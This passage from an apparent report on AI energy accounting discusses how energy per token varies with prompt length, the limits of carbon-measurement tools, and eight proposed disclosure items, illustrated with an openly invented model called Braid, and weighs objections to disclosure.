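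The token is a natural unit for reporting a language model's energy use, but energy per token varies with the length of the prompt. Krupp and colleagues fitted an equation to measurements on two H200s. For a request with a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, it gives 0.15 joules per token, counting input and output together. With a 100,000-token prompt, the figure falls to 0.08 because the energy of the answer is spread over more tokens. With 200,000, it rises to 0.11 as the quadratic term becomes dominant. A provider could therefore halve its reported energy per token by choosing a 100,000-token prompt instead of a 10,000-token one. Energy per request varies even more, since one request can use 13 times as much energy as another.

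The AI Energy Score, a project led by researchers at Hugging Face and Salesforce, runs each model on a fixed set of 1,000 inputs per task and awards up to five stars for low GPU energy. Using the same inputs and hardware for every model makes the results much easier to compare than companies' own figures. But the test measures energy use only at the input lengths in that set, and rankings can change with length. In the earlier example, the transformer would use less energy than the invented hybrid at 1,000 tokens but more at 100,000.

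Miñoza and colleagues propose a score that divides a model's effective parameters, adjusted for number format, by the grams of CO2 it emits per request. A model with twice the effective parameters and 1.9 times the emissions would get a better score, even if it gave the same answer. For this reason, they recommend reading the score alongside absolute emissions.

*AI-CARE* (Santosh, Baride and Rizk, 2026) combines accuracy and carbon into a score that depends on the best and worst models in the comparison, so adding one very wasteful model would improve the scores of most of the others. The paper's plots of accuracy against carbon avoid this problem and are more useful than the score.

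In a draft regulation, the European Commission (2026) sets out a scheme to rate the sustainability of data centres. Because the scheme rates buildings rather than models, a well-cooled data centre could earn a good rating whatever models its servers ran.

### What the measuring tools miss

Several free programs record energy and convert it to carbon, which spares researchers from writing their own:

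| Tool | What it reads | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| CodeCarbon | GPU power from Nvidia's sensors, processor power from Intel's | A fixed power for memory; 475 g/kWh if the location is unknown |
| Carbontracker | GPU and processor power during the first rounds of training | Later rounds use as much energy as the early ones |
| Experiment Impact Tracker | GPU, processor and memory power, split between programs | One program's use of a chip determines its share of the power |
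| EcoLogits | The model's name and the number of output tokens | The size and hardware of closed models; no GPU energy for input |
| Green Algorithms, ML CO2 Impact | Nothing, because users enter the hardware and running time | A chip's power follows from its rating |

According to Pathania and colleagues, CodeCarbon assumed that memory draws 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes. The rule is reasonable, but it can fail on large machines. For a server with 2,048 gigabytes, it gives 768 watts, more than an H100's maximum power draw. Newer versions of CodeCarbon estimate memory power from the number of memory modules instead.

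Carbontracker's forecast lets researchers stop a wasteful training run early. But the forecast would be too low if they lengthened the training sequences near the end of the run, as Meta did for Llama 3.

Sensors limit accuracy too. Ezeani, Friday and colleagues (2026) report in *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* that programs such as CodeCarbon and Carbontracker can read only the data available to the running process, not the power of the whole server. Pathania and colleagues add that most rented virtual machines block access to the processor's energy counters. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025), Raphael Fischer compared CodeCarbon and simpler estimates with external meters and found that both followed the general pattern of energy use but had errors of up to 40%.

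An error of 40% probably doesn't stay the same at every input length, because slow sensors affect short runs more. If it did, it would matter less, because the curve would keep its shape. EcoLogits can't show how energy use grows with prompt length. To measure a superlinear design, researchers therefore have to choose the lengths themselves, use a tool that reads the hardware, and make each run last several seconds.

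### What to disclose about a new design

Eight items would let a reader check the cost of a new design and apply it to another workload:

1. The cost formula with its constants, the model's dimensions and the counting convention. Two designs can both be O(n²) and differ more than a hundredfold in the work per pair of tokens.
2. The number of operations and the measured energy at four or more lengths, with prompts and answers separate. If energy grows faster than operations, the cause is probably data movement or poor software, which engineers may be able to fix.
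3. The effective exponent between each pair of neighbouring lengths. AlphaFold 2's exponent was much lower for short proteins than for long ones, so a single value would mislead users of one or the other.
4. The crossover length against a well-tuned baseline, in both operations and energy, with the baseline's software named. A slow baseline can make almost any new design look good.
5. Quality at equal energy, from several sizes of the baseline. A new design has to beat the larger conventional model that the same energy could run.
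6. The hardware, number format, batch size, caching and measuring method. The batch size alone can matter more than the choice of design.
7. The energy of all development runs, with the final run listed separately. The final run may be only a small part of the total, as it was for Olmo 3.
8. The carbon assumptions, on a line of their own. A reader in another country can then replace the carbon intensity without having to work backwards from a total.

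Most of this fits on half a page. The example below describes Braid, an invented language model. Its attention does twice as much work per pair of tokens as standard attention, but the model needs fewer parameters. The baseline is a transformer with 3.2 billion parameters. The baseline and all the numbers are also invented, but the numbers are consistent with one another and plausible for current chips.

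| Prompt (tokens) | Braid, operations (trillion FLOPs) | Baseline, operations (trillion FLOPs) | Braid, energy (joules) | Baseline, energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| 4,000 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 33 |
| 16,000 | 155 | 146 | 242 | 171 |
| 64,000 | 1,570 | 1,110 | 2,810 | 1,330 |

| Item | Entry for Braid (invented) |
|---|---|
| Cost formula | 2Nn + 4n²dL FLOPs per prompt, with N = 2.4 billion, d = 2,560 and L = 30; a multiplication and an addition count as two |
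| Fitted energy | 0.0055·n + 6.0 × 10⁻⁷·n² joules per prompt, for 1,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Generated tokens | 0.1 joules each after 1,000 tokens, 0.3 after 16,000, 0.9 after 64,000 |
| Effective exponent of prompt energy | 1.2 from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, 1.5 to 16,000, 1.8 to 64,000 |
| Crossover with the baseline | 4,600 tokens in energy, 11,800 in operations |
| Quality at equal energy | Document questions, 4,000 tokens: Braid 62%, baseline 61%. At 64,000 tokens: Braid 62%, an 8-billion-parameter baseline 70% |
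| Conditions | One H200, 16-bit numbers, 8 prompts at a time, new random prompts, prefix caching off, GPU energy only, spread of ±3% over 5 trials |
| Development energy | Final run 11 MWh, 212 other runs 19 MWh, GPU only |
| Carbon assumptions | Server factor 1.74, PUE 1.2, location-based 400 g/kWh; 25 tonnes for development |

A company whose users send 1,000-token prompts would use 19% less prompt energy with Braid than with the baseline, but a company whose users send 64,000-token prompts would use more than twice as much. An energy label based on short prompts would make Braid look like the better choice for both companies.

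Counting operations alone would give a crossover of 11,800 tokens, which is two and a half times too high. Braid's attention program uses the chip less efficiently than the baseline's, so each of its operations takes more energy. Better software could move the crossover up towards 11,800, which is a good reason to publish both values.

The specimen also shows how a single exponent can mislead. Over the whole range, Braid's energy grows roughly as n^1.5. Extending that curve from 64,000 to 256,000 tokens predicts about 22,000 joules, but the fitted formula predicts 41,000. The formula's prediction is also a guess, because nobody tested it at that length.

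### Objections to disclosure

Companies may object that these figures would reveal trade secrets. A competitor could work out a model's size from the dimensions in the formula for its computation. They could learn much less from its measured energy use, which also depends on the chips, the batch size and the software. IBM and Writer have published training energy without obvious harm.

A company that considers even this too sensitive could divide every value by the energy used at 1,000 tokens and publish only the ratios. These would show how energy use grows with input length but not how large it is. Competitors can already learn something similar by timing responses to longer and longer prompts. Secrecy therefore seems a fair reason to withhold a commercial model's dimensions, but a weak reason to withhold how its energy use grows.

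Small laboratories have a better case for omitting a matched comparison. Measuring two designs at four input lengths takes little effort. Four five-second trials of each design at each length take less than three minutes in total and use about 31 Wh on a 700-watt chip, excluding warm-up. Tuning a baseline and training several sizes of it is more expensive, and a university group may not be able to afford it. Such a group could compare its design with published models and state that the comparison is not matched.

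Rules could also require the full disclosure only from the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware. From 2020 to 2023, these papers accounted for 84–90% of the GPU capacity that Chen and colleagues could count, so the requirement would cover most of the capacity, though not necessarily most of the energy.

Reviewers might also mark down groups with old chips or a dirty power grid. Wegmeth and colleagues found that the carbon footprint of the same experiments varied by a factor of up to 10 depending on the hardware and up to 12 depending on the location. Reporting operations, energy and carbon separately would help reviewers judge the design rather than the laboratory's budget. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers at one large conference already tended to use slightly more GPUs than rejected ones, although the two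 distributions were very similar.

Critics can also point out that precise-looking numbers give a false sense of certainty. Even specialists publish conflicting figures. *Green Recommender Systems* gives the average emissions of a deep-learning paper as 2,909 kilograms in its abstract and 3,297 in its introduction. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, Wang and colleagues estimated emissions of 1,010 tonnes, while Meta had reported 1,900.

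But withholding figures doesn't stop bad ones from spreading. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated the claim that a query uses 3 Wh, or that it uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. Both claims go back to a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no role at OpenAI, and to a figure for searches that Google published in 2009. It is better to publish ranges, round to two digits and give enough raw data for others to find mistakes.

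Price doesn't tell users enough about a request's energy use. Providers commonly charge a fixed price per token, so the price of a prompt grows linearly even when its energy use doesn't. Doubling a 100,000-token prompt doubles the price of the input but, by the equation from Krupp and colleagues, nearly triples the energy of the request. Prices also include profit, discounts for cached text and the cost of chips that may be scarce, so a higher price for very long prompts is at best a hint that they cost more to serve.

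Running time is a better guide to energy use, particularly for large prompts and video, where the chip runs near its power limit. It is much less reliable for text generation, where power varies widely. If a paper gives the running time, the number of chips, their average power and the batch size, readers can calculate the energy.

Disclosure may still not change what people do. Earlier studies of feedback on energy use were mostly short and involved small groups who probably already cared about the environment. A trial called E-SCOUT, described in the abstracts that Ezeani and colleagues edited, will give researchers at six or more organisations energy and carbon figures for their own computing jobs for six months. The organisers plan to assign whole departments at random, which should help them test whether the feedback leads researchers to run fewer or more efficient jobs. The trial won't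 test whether customers would choose a different model if they could see energy curves, which no company has yet published.
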